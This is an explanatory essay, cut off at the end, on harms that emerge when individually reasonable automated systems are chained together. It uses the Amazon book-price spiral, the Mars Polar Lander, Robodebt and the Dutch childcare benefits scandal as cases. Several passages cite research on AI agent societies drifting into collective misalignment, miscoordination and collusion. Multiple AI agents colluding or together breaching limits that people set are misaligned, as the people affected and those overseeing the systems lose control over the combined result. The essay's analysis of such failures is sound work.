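# When Reasonable Automated Systems Cause Harm Together

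## What it means for reasonable systems to combine into harm

An automated system that sets prices, checks tax returns or sorts complaints usually takes data from other systems and passes its results to more of them. Together, these systems can cause harm even when each one works as designed. Safety engineers have long studied such accidents in spacecraft, aircraft and industrial plants, and the same problem now arises for AI systems that act with little supervision.

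A case from 2011 shows the mechanism at its simplest. Two booksellers on Amazon, bordeebook and profnath, each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) reported that a member of his lab went to buy a copy and found the cheaper one listed at $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the listing daily and worked out how each seller set its price. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

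If profnath charges p, then bordeebook charges 1.270589p, and profnath's next price is

0.9983 × 1.270589 × p ≈ 1.268p

so every full round raises both prices by about 27 percent. From an illustrative start of $100, the price reaches about $1,080 after 10 rounds and $11,600 after 20, and it passes $23 million at round 52. The real prices peaked on April 18, 2011, at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had looked, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

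Each rule was reasonable on its own. Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller, while bordeebook probably had no copy and needed enough margin to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. Against a rival who stays at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, and prices then stop changing. When the two sellers keep repricing against each other, prices rise without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would halve their prices in about 204 rounds, and neither could tell that from its own multiplier.

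### Components, chains and AI agents

Each pricing program was a *component*, meaning one automated system, rule or AI agent within a larger arrangement. Components form a *chain* when one's output becomes another's input or changes the conditions under which it acts. A *handoff* is the point where one component passes data, a decision or a task to another. On Amazon, the handoff was the public price listing. A component's *specification* is what its owners required it to do, fixed before anyone knew the outcome.

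*Composition* means joining components into a whole. A property composes if the whole has it whenever every part does. Being steel composes, since a machine with only steel parts is a steel machine, but costing less than $100 does not, since the prices of the parts add up. Much of the argument about linked systems is about whether safety composes, and there are proofs on this question. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, takes the practical view that checking each component cannot replace checking the system.

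An *AI agent* is a system that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to plan and act over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. The study counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including messages and files that both can edit. When the researchers consulted companies in mid-2026, few were connecting agents on purpose, except through coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. But agents working for different employees could already affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code, links that nobody had designed, like the one between the two booksellers.

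An agent is *aligned in isolation* if evaluators tested it alone and found that it followed its developer's or user's intentions. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that "intentions" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. For example, if an agent is told to clear a backlog of complaints by Friday and closes them all unread, it has followed the instruction but missed the broader goal.

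Researchers also use the word "aligned" in different ways. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the individual agents count as aligned because they behave well when queried alone and pass standard safety evaluations. Other experiments reviewed by Großmann measure whether an agent keeps to its own default opinion, or how well its solutions follow a list of ethical principles. According to Großmann, none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. "Aligned in isolation" is therefore a test result, and it covers only what the test measured. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also points out that evaluating each agent alone cannot always reveal the failures that come from interaction. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

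### Four patterns

Components that each work as designed can still cause harm when one responds wrongly to another's signal. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in December 1999, had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect touchdown and trigger engine shutdown. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the craft still hung from its parachute. According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, the software treated any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings as a landing. The engines would then have stopped about 40 metres up, and the craft would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second. The review board found the evidence for this compelling, but had no flight data to confirm it and could not rule out other causes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability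 Organizations*, treat the loss as a model case of an accident among "perfectly functioning components".

Actions that are each permitted can also add up to a result that nobody permitted. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents that divide office work, uses the example of a customer who collects credits from several service agents. If five agents may each grant $50 and the company allows $150 per customer in total, the fourth credit breaks the company's rule even though every agent has kept to its own. The company's cap is a *shared limit*, a bound on the combined effect of several components that none of them enforces alone. The agents' individual limits can guarantee the shared limit only if their sum stays within it and no agent can pay twice. The customer's complaint still gets resolved, so checking whether the agents finished the task would not reveal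 the violation.

The booksellers' spiral was a *feedback loop*, in which a component's output returns, through other components, as its own input. Such a loop can also include people. Ensign and colleagues, whose 2018 work on predictive policing Großmann summarises, studied software that directs police to areas with more recorded crime. More police in an area record more crime there, and the software uses the new records to send still more police. Ensign and colleagues showed that this process can keep escalating even when the records are accurate for the places police patrol. The distortion comes from where the police looked, so a test of the records' accuracy would miss it.

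*Correlated failure* means that many components make the same mistake at once because they share a design, data or a model. In an example from Dulac and colleagues, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs without their O-ring seals. If each engine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion flights. A shared cause can raise that chance to nearly one in a thousand. AI agents can share their entire design, data and model, since a company can run any number of copies from one specification, and Reid and colleagues observe that one flaw then repeats identically across all of them.

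This last pattern differs from the others because the engines did not need to affect one another. Each would have lost its oil even on a separate aircraft. The shared error removed the protection that three engines should give over one.

### A test for blaming the connection

Almost any failure of a large system will fit one of these patterns if the pattern is applied loosely enough. In his theory of "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in unfamiliar ways. Dulac and colleagues credit Perrow with finding the right risk factors but reject his conclusion, because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, and ignored simpler designs with looser links. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents,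 and that its concepts are too ill-defined to show which ones.

Research on AI agents runs the same risk. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that readers can easily mistake a failure in a system with many agents for a failure caused by having many agents. Reid and colleagues write that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", but also that many of the failures they examine spread or amplify a fault in a single agent. An organisation under investigation also has reason to blame the interaction, because it can then avoid blaming anyone in particular.

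Three questions help to separate the cases:

1. Did each component meet its specification?
2. Was that specification lawful, and fit for the use people made of it?
3. Would the harm have arisen with the components apart, and would repairing one alone have prevented it?

The specification must predate the outcome. Otherwise, as Großmann argues, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a "catch-all explanation" that no evidence could refute. Courts similarly judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. The bookselling case is weaker on this point than it looks, because Eisen was guessing at what the programs' owners wanted. Eisen inferred both rules from the prices, and the inference about what the programs did is safe because the multipliers held for a week.

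Meeting a specification proves little if the specification was wrong. Dulac and colleagues trace most software-related accidents to errors in the requirements, where the software did what its programmers intended but they had misunderstood what it should do. A component may also be safe in one system and dangerous in another, so nobody can judge a chemical plant's safety by inspecting one valve. A system can also meet its specification and still be unlawful, as when a benefits program flawlessly calculates debts using a formula the law does not allow. The fault in that case is in the policy, because clerks applying the same formula by hand would do the same harm.

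Fitness for use is also easy to overlook in stories about AI. A November 2025 column, *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, opens with a fictional disaster in which cloud companies' agents mistake a rush of orders for a cyberattack, and power companies' agents respond to the resulting surge in demand with blackouts. It warns of agents "each doing exactly what it's meant to". That may be true, but a rule that locks out new customers whenever many arrive at once deserves scrutiny before anyone blames the interaction between the agents.

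Yang and colleagues proposed taking the components apart by comparing a system with and without the suspected connection. If the harm stays largely unchanged without the connection, the system inherited the fault from a component. If the harm shrinks, the connection amplified it, and if the harm vanishes, the combination produced it. This comparison doesn't work for harms like collusion, which has no meaning for a single agent, so investigators have to keep the connection and vary something else.

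Showing that each component is harmless on its own is not enough to establish a failure of interaction. A cracked brake line hurts nobody until it is connected to a car, yet no one would call the resulting crash a failure of interaction. We must also ask whether bringing one component up to its own specification would have prevented the harm. If so, that component was at fault. The case for blaming the connection is strongest when every component already met a sound specification and no change to a single one would have prevented the harm.

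The customer credits example easily passes this test, because if one agent lost all its authority, the other four could still pay out $200 against a limit of $150. That example is constructed, and real cases are less clear-cut. The booksellers' price spiral needed both programs, but either owner could easily have prevented it by setting a price ceiling. Eisen noted that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices.

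The Mars lander is a worse example of harm without a faulty part. Spaceflight Now reported in March 2000 that Thomas Young, who led an independent assessment for NASA, gave the underlying cause as "inadequate software design and systems tests". According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but did not word the requirement specifically enough. Engineers also tested the whole lander with its touchdown sensors wired wrongly, and did not repeat the test with the wiring corrected. The legs and the software may each have met their written requirements, as Dulac and colleagues maintain. But the software's requirement was unfit for legs that gave false signals, and a change to the software alone would probably have saved the craft. The lander is still a real example of a handoff that changed a signal's meaning.

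Answers like these depend on records. To attribute a broken rule to interaction between agents, Ma and colleagues require more than the violation alone. Investigators must identify where the agents interacted, show how that contributed to the violation, show that the rule no longer held at the end, and cite the recorded steps that connect the interaction to the violation. If the evidence can't settle whether the rule held, they leave the case unassessed. Eisen could reconstruct the booksellers' loop because the handoff was a public web page. Inside a government agency or a stock exchange, the handoffs are hidden, and it usually takes an inquiry, an audit or a lawsuit to reveal them.

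## Robodebt: what a royal commission found

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to claim back welfare payments from people whose tax records did not match the earnings they had reported. The scheme, known as Robodebt, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry led by Catherine Holmes with legal power to compel testimony and documents. Two web pages, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), reproduce the commission's overview of the scheme, which is detailed enough to follow a single record from one handoff to the next. All sums are in Australian dollars.

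### One record through the chain

Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight in the first half of a financial year, $26,000 in total, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefits. The benefit, at rates invented for this example, is $500 a fortnight, cut by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 in that fortnight. The worker correctly reports no earnings in the second half, receives 13 payments of $500, and owes nothing.

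The record starts at the Australian Taxation Office, which collects yearly pay figures from employers to assess income tax, based on the total for the year regardless of when it was earned. Employers also stated a period of employment, but they could give the whole financial year, so the worker's record may show $26,000 over 12 months even though the job lasted six.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, then ran software that compared the tax figure with the worker's own reports. In this example, the software compares a year of pay with half a year of reports, so it finds a $26,000 mismatch even though the worker reported honestly. The department had made such comparisons for years because a mismatch is a good reason to check a file, but under Robodebt the worker had to explain the mismatch.

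A letter told the worker to go online and account for the difference. The letter was meant to collect missing facts, but at the next step a lack of reply was taken to mean that no facts were missing. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The department wrote to the last address it held, sometimes years after the person had left benefits. Other people logged on and confirmed the employer's name and the yearly total, which were both correct. According to the commission, nobody warned them that the department would use this answer to raise a debt.

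If the worker didn't reply or couldn't produce acceptable evidence, the software divided the pay evenly across the fortnights in the stated period:

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

The department had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that it reflected their earnings. Averaging gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage, but here it gives an income that the worker did not have in any fortnight of the year. Michigan's unemployment agency spread income in a similar way. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, the averaging came before the letter. Whichever came first, the worker had to disprove the department's inference about their pay.

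The benefit formula then took the average as actual income:

reduction = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $350 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × $350 = $4,550

The formula is correct, since a person who really earned $1,000 a fortnight would have been entitled to only $150. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty, here $455, which would bring the demand to $5,005.

More generally, if the worker earns Y dollars in the working half of the year, the false debt is Y/4 − $1,950. The debt begins when Y passes $7,800 and grows by 25 cents with each further dollar earned. When Y is $33,800, the debt is $6,500, and the department would claim back every payment the worker received.

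Correct dates would solve this case. The pay would average $2,000 a fortnight over the 13 fortnights of the job, and none of it would fall in the months on benefits. But correct dates would not help people with irregular work. A casual employee who earns $2,000 every second fortnight also averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate a $350 overpayment for every fortnight without work. The real system had some rules to allow for people's varied circumstances, but it still relied on dividing pay evenly.

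In the last step, recovery, the department could deduct money from current benefits, send debt collectors or seize a tax refund. These tools are meant for collecting established debts, but here the department used them to collect estimated debts that nobody had checked.

Deanna Amato, whose case later went to the Federal Court, learned of her debt only after the government had collected part of it. The *Explainer* (2019) from Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, describes a $2,754 debt, letters sent to an old address, and a penalty for not answering them. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019) reports that the government sent eight letters and took her entire refund of $1,709.87. Before the trial, the court heard that the department had recalculated her debt at less than two dollars.

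### What happened to the staff checks

In the older process, a mismatch went to a compliance officer, who read the file, contacted the recipient and, if questions remained, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Officers handled about 20,000 such files a year, chosen for having the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. For Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, or about 14 times as many per year. The projected savings depended on running most of the reviews online without staff.

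Officials therefore designed the process to keep people away from staff. They deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters and told officers to direct callers to the website. Recipients now had to find evidence for periods up to five years back, although the department could have demanded it from employers itself. When the scheme started, the department told people on its website to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

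The department launched the full online version in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. It went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. The commission also found that the software sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and that it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. By January 27, 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

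### The people and the money

Sources count the victims differently. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney (2026) cites the commission's count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The two counts probably cover different sets of debts, since the class action separated debts based on averaging from debts that the department raised after people supplied their own income details.

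The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, the scheme cost $565.2 million, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

The harm was visible within months. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers reported on families who received debt notices at Christmas, people who first heard of a debt from a collector, and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December 2016 and identified averaging as a source of the errors. Beach later referred to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt demand.

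### What officials had been told

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the Social Security Act 1991, which bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. A policy adviser added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015, officials sent ministers a document stating that, on the department's advice, the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it and agreed that work should proceed on the necessary changes.

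By March 3, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was required and that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25.

Later warnings had little more effect. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort". Its author cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but said the process had since changed to let recipients correct the data. The commission found this untrue, because recipients had always been able to correct the data. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's business rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for years.

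Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly set aside debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also concluded in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The government never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

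### Courts, settlements and a corruption investigation

Two people's lawsuits finally forced the government to change the scheme. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that the debt in the first case, brought by a woman named Masterton, had no legal basis. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the lawsuit. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On November 19 the government announced it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

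The Federal Court made its orders in Amato's case eight days later. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the department had spread her yearly income across 26 fortnights, and that the court could not have been satisfied she owed the amount claimed. The penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful. The government had conceded these points and agreed to the orders, so it never defended income averaging at trial.

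In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, a total of $1.751 billion. A class action settlement in 2021 added $112 million. The royal commission then made thousands of documents public, and two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement. They argued that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful or did not care whether it was, and knew it would cause harm or did not care whether it did.

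The government settled again in 2025, for up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. By Carney's count, that brings the scheme's total to about $2.4 billion. Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt demand materially contributed to the death. Many victims can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, and assessing larger individual claims may take until July 2028. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned to exempt the payments, to about 125,000 people, from tax and income tests.

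The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on the six people in 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

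### A bad join or a bad policy

Robodebt can look like a failure in how its steps were connected. The tax office's figures were suitable for assessing yearly tax, the matching software was useful for choosing files to check, and the benefit formula was correct for real fortnightly earnings. The harm came from how each step interpreted the previous step's output, so that a yearly total became a fortnightly wage without anyone falsifying a number. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) studies the scheme as a failed IT project and puts more weight on how the government built the system.

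Whiteford (2021) analyses the scheme as a policy failure. Paul Henman, whom Carney cites, argues that it was not a "techno-failure" and blames a public service too eager to please ministers. Carney observes that researchers largely agree about the harms but disagree about how much to blame law, administration and technology.

The answers to the three questions from the previous section support the policy reading. Some components, such as the software that deleted declared income, did not meet their own specifications, but those faults were secondary because averaging did exactly what officials had designed it to do. That design was unlawful. Carney identifies three legal errors in it: using average income in place of actual income, making recipients disprove the debt, and demanding payment without adequate proof.

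The tax data and the matching were technically sound for their original purposes, but their legal standing is less certain. Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* noted that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had questioned whether the data exchange was lawful. The commission recommended that the government seek legal advice on the whole process.

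The scheme's history allows a rough version of the comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend, between a system with the suspected connection and one without it. Before 2015, the department used tax data and matching, but an officer looked for evidence of actual pay before raising a debt. In 2015 it also ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax figure if the recipient did not respond. Averaging that figure by hand gives the same false debt as averaging it by computer. The damage therefore came from the rule about what counted as proof, and changing that rule alone would have prevented it.

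Automation still mattered, because it let the department apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had checked the results. Linking the systems also made the error harder to find by examining any one of them. The Ombudsman reviewed the business rules and concluded that the scheme produced accurate debts "based on the available information". That information did not include when people had earned their money, which the law required. Officials had misled him, so his review doesn't show what he would have found if they had been honest. But an auditor who only checked whether the software followed its rules could have reached the same conclusion without being deceived.

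### What compelled evidence can establish

The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Evidence on that scale can show what advice officials held, when they received it and what they left out of a Cabinet proposal, and can support inferences about what they must have understood. For example, between February and March 2015, the planned number of reviews stayed at 866,857 and the expected savings fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. Holmes concluded that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that the plan no longer included averaging.

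Conclusions about a particular person's state of mind are less certain. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme relied heavily on emails and briefing papers because direct evidence of what happened was "so lacking". Its findings also do not bind a court. Beach described the report as hearsay and opinion, although he could use it when deciding whether to approve a settlement. The misfeasance claim never went to trial.

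The same conduct can also meet one legal standard but not another. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. That is a failure of ministerial responsibility but not necessarily corruption. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because criminal courts cannot admit key statements that they and others made during the investigation.

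The commission also could not say how often averaging was wrong. To count the false positives, or debts raised against people who did not owe them, investigators would have to compare a sample of averaged debts with people's actual payslips, many of which no longer exist. The government refunded averaged debts without first working out what each person really owed. Some recipients had been overpaid, and the commission could not tell how many of the recovered debts would have been too small to be worth collecting.

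## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what inquiries and regulators found

The Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefit, also demanded money from people who did not owe it. Many parents had made a real but small mistake, such as leaving a signature off a contract, and the office demanded back everything it had paid them. Unlike Robodebt, its system did not depend on misreading anyone's income. The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

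The size of the debts came from a rule that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The discriminatory algorithm often blamed for the scandal came later, and the office used it only to choose which applications staff should check.

### One family through the chain

The benefit began in 2005. Parents estimated their childcare costs for the coming year and received the state's share in advance, with few checks. The tax office settled the true amount afterwards, often years later, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written at the Dutch parliament's request by the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law. The state's share ranged from a third of the costs for high earners to 96 percent for low earners. Parents paid the rest and needed bank statements to prove it.

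Paying the benefit in advance is sensible because parents need the money when the childcare bill arrives. But if the amount is later reduced, they owe the difference.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €22,000. The state pays €20,000 and the parent pays €2,000, but the parent can document only €1,500 of their payments.

The tax office used a "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, based on earlier examples of correct and incorrect ones. The Venice Commission links the model to a computer system from 2011, while Amnesty International's study of it, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), dates it to 2013. Civil servants reviewed the applications with high scores but could not see what had produced a score. The scores were meant to select files for review, but according to Amnesty, the office suspended a parent's payments as soon as the model selected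 them, before anyone had read the file.

The reviewer now finds the missing €500. If the office reduced the benefit in proportion, the parent would owe

€500 × (€20,000 ÷ €22,000) ≈ €455

Under what officials called the "all or nothing" approach, the parent owed the full €20,000, or 44 times the proportional amount. The multiplier is the total cost of the childcare divided by the undocumented sum, so it was largest for the smallest mistakes. If only €50 had been undocumented, the parent would still have owed €20,000, or 440 times the proportional amount.

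The office could go back five years, and the same gap in each year would bring the debt to €100,000. Poorer families also owed more for the same mistake, because they had received more. On childcare costs of €22,000, a family whose benefit covered 96 percent of costs would have to repay €21,120, and a family at the lowest rate about €7,300.

Reviewers could flag a parent as a fraudster for even a minor error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking. The parent in this example meets both conditions. The label ruled out repayment in instalments, so the parent owed €20,000 at once instead of about €833 a month over two years. Amnesty International found that the office used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

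The recovery rule multiplied the harm by turning €455 into a debt of €20,000. The model affected whose file a civil servant opened, and the label affected how soon the money was due, but neither could increase the amount owed.

Between 2012 and 2019, the office applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The Venice Commission cites a finding that 94 percent of these labels were unjustified, because staff had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds. This figure is closer to a count of false positives than anything the Robodebt commission could produce, but it measures how many accusations lacked support, and some of those parents may have been at fault.

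### Group investigations and the fraud list

The office also pursued parents whom no model had selected. In 2013 the public learned that a criminal ring had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and leave. The scheme did not involve childcare benefit, but politicians demanded a tougher approach to all benefit fraud.

The tax office set up a team called CAF to pursue people or businesses that might be helping others commit fraud. Staff across the ministries involved could send it tips. In one investigation, CAF 11, the office stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a particular childminding agency. The team assumed that 80 percent of recipients were "bad" and 20 percent "good". The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the case covered 232 families. Even if the team's assumption had been right, about 46 of them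 would have been innocent. Investigators eventually found no fraud.

The office also recorded suspicions in FSV, a shared database it introduced in 2013. *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024) describes how it worked. Divisions responsible for individuals, small businesses, large companies, criminal investigations and benefits all entered "signals" of possible fraud, each following its own procedure. The benefits fraud desk sent signals to outside government bodies before its own teams had verified them. Police, prosecutors and municipalities could receive information from the database and interpret it for themselves.

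### Two parliamentary inquiries

On December 17, 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The committee concluded that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office. It also found that the finance ministry had run the benefit as a "mass process" and rarely looked at individual situations (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

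As in Australia, officials had received a clear internal warning. The tax office's chief legal adviser described serious problems with the benefit in a 2017 memo. Officials left the memo out of the factsheets they prepared for the responsible minister in 2019. Parliament received a version without the most important passages in October 2020 and did not receive the full text until that December.

A second committee, which could question witnesses under oath, held 40 hearings on how this had happened. Its conclusions, in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concern the law and the budget more than the software. Lawmakers had made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and then treated their mistakes as fraud. Agencies had to justify spending with "business cases" that counted reclaimed money as a return, which gave them a reason to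 look for fraud where there was none. The committee found that unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores had "exacerbated" the effect on people. It also warned that the underlying patterns remained.

Nobody knows exactly how many families the scandal affected. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 each. DutchNews.nl (2025) put the estimated cost of compensation at €14 billion. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Some of these families may have had other difficulties, so the figure does not show how many children would have stayed at home without the scandal.

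### Nationality and the risk model

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax office had processed nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways. According to BTW Media, the authority found that the office had processed data on dual nationality, used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and selected people for investigation by nationality. The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for these breaches, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over the fraud database.

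Amnesty studied the model through the authority's report, government documents and parliamentary debates. It found that the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input and gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship, which Amnesty called racial profiling. The documents establish that the input existed, but not how much it contributed to any particular score, because it was one of many indicators in a model that kept adjusting itself.

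The tax office admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. This practice was separate from the model's use of Dutch citizenship as an input, although people often confuse the two. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality would presumably count as a "yes" for Dutch citizenship, so that input does not explain the extra scrutiny.

A later study gives a better idea of how unequal the outcomes were. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. According to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022), it found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face supervisory action. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published the odds ratios for separate steps:

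| Step | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Group investigation (CAF) | 16.10 | not available |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry in the fraud database | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. An odds ratio of 8.39 means that one group is roughly eight times as likely to be selected only when selection is rare. If the office selected 50 out of 100 parents of Dutch descent, the same ratio would mean that it selected about 89 out of 100 parents of foreign descent, which is less than twice as many.

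The largest disparity in 2014 was in the group investigations, which started from tips that staff passed on, so switching off the model would have left much of the discrimination in place. The disparities do not prove that the citizenship input caused the model's share of the discrimination, because other inputs, such as income, can differ between the groups.

The model could not have caused the scandal alone. It did not set the recovery rule or choose the parents in CAF 11, and a civil servant reviewed the applications it selected. Amnesty, one of its harshest critics, called it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Under a proportional recovery rule, the model would still have discriminated, but a parent with €500 in undocumented costs would have owed €455.

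### What a system-safety analysis adds

The inquiries established who had failed in their duties. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), asked how the tax office's processes had caused harm in daily use. They applied systems theoretic process analysis, a safety-engineering method that looks for broken parts and for missing or conflicting controls between components. They used a language model to search existing documents, chiefly a 2021 investigation of the fraud database by the accounting firm PwC, so their explanation is new but the facts were already known.

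The first of the three hazards they identified was poor coordination. Several divisions could enter and update signals in the same database under different standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had registered, changed or acted on a signal. This lowered the quality of the data that every later decision relied on.

The second was a feedback loop. The office kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and people stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. The office's risk models passed any new signal about them to a caseworker. Until 2019, the office also used data from the list to train and test those models.

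Such a loop can mislead a model. Suppose 5 percent of parents make a mistake, whether or not they are on the list. Staff check all 1,000 parents on the list, but only 100 of 1,000 others. They find 50 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. A model that treats every unchecked application as correct will learn that parents on the list are ten times as likely to make a mistake. Enbergs and colleagues do not measure how many false accusations the real loop added.

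The third hazard was a misunderstanding between two offices. Caseworkers used a checkbox called "1x1" to show that a person's file needed individual assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre believed it marked proven fraudsters and refused those people a personal payment plan. According to Enbergs, the centre had no direct access to the fraud database and worked from lists that other offices sent.

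The inquiries' findings about harsh policy do not explain how staff could follow the rules correctly and together punish someone whom nobody had found guilty. A caseworker could tick the box correctly, a debt collector could correctly apply the rule against payment plans for fraudsters, and even a more humane minister might not have noticed the combined effect.

The analysis also leaves out the step that did the most damage, which was recovering the whole benefit. In his thesis on the same case, Enbergs treated policy, including this recovery, as a condition outside the system because the designers of a database cannot change the law. That is a practical choice for an engineer, but a tax office that fixed all three hazards could still have sent the parent in the example a bill for €20,000.

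### Digital cages

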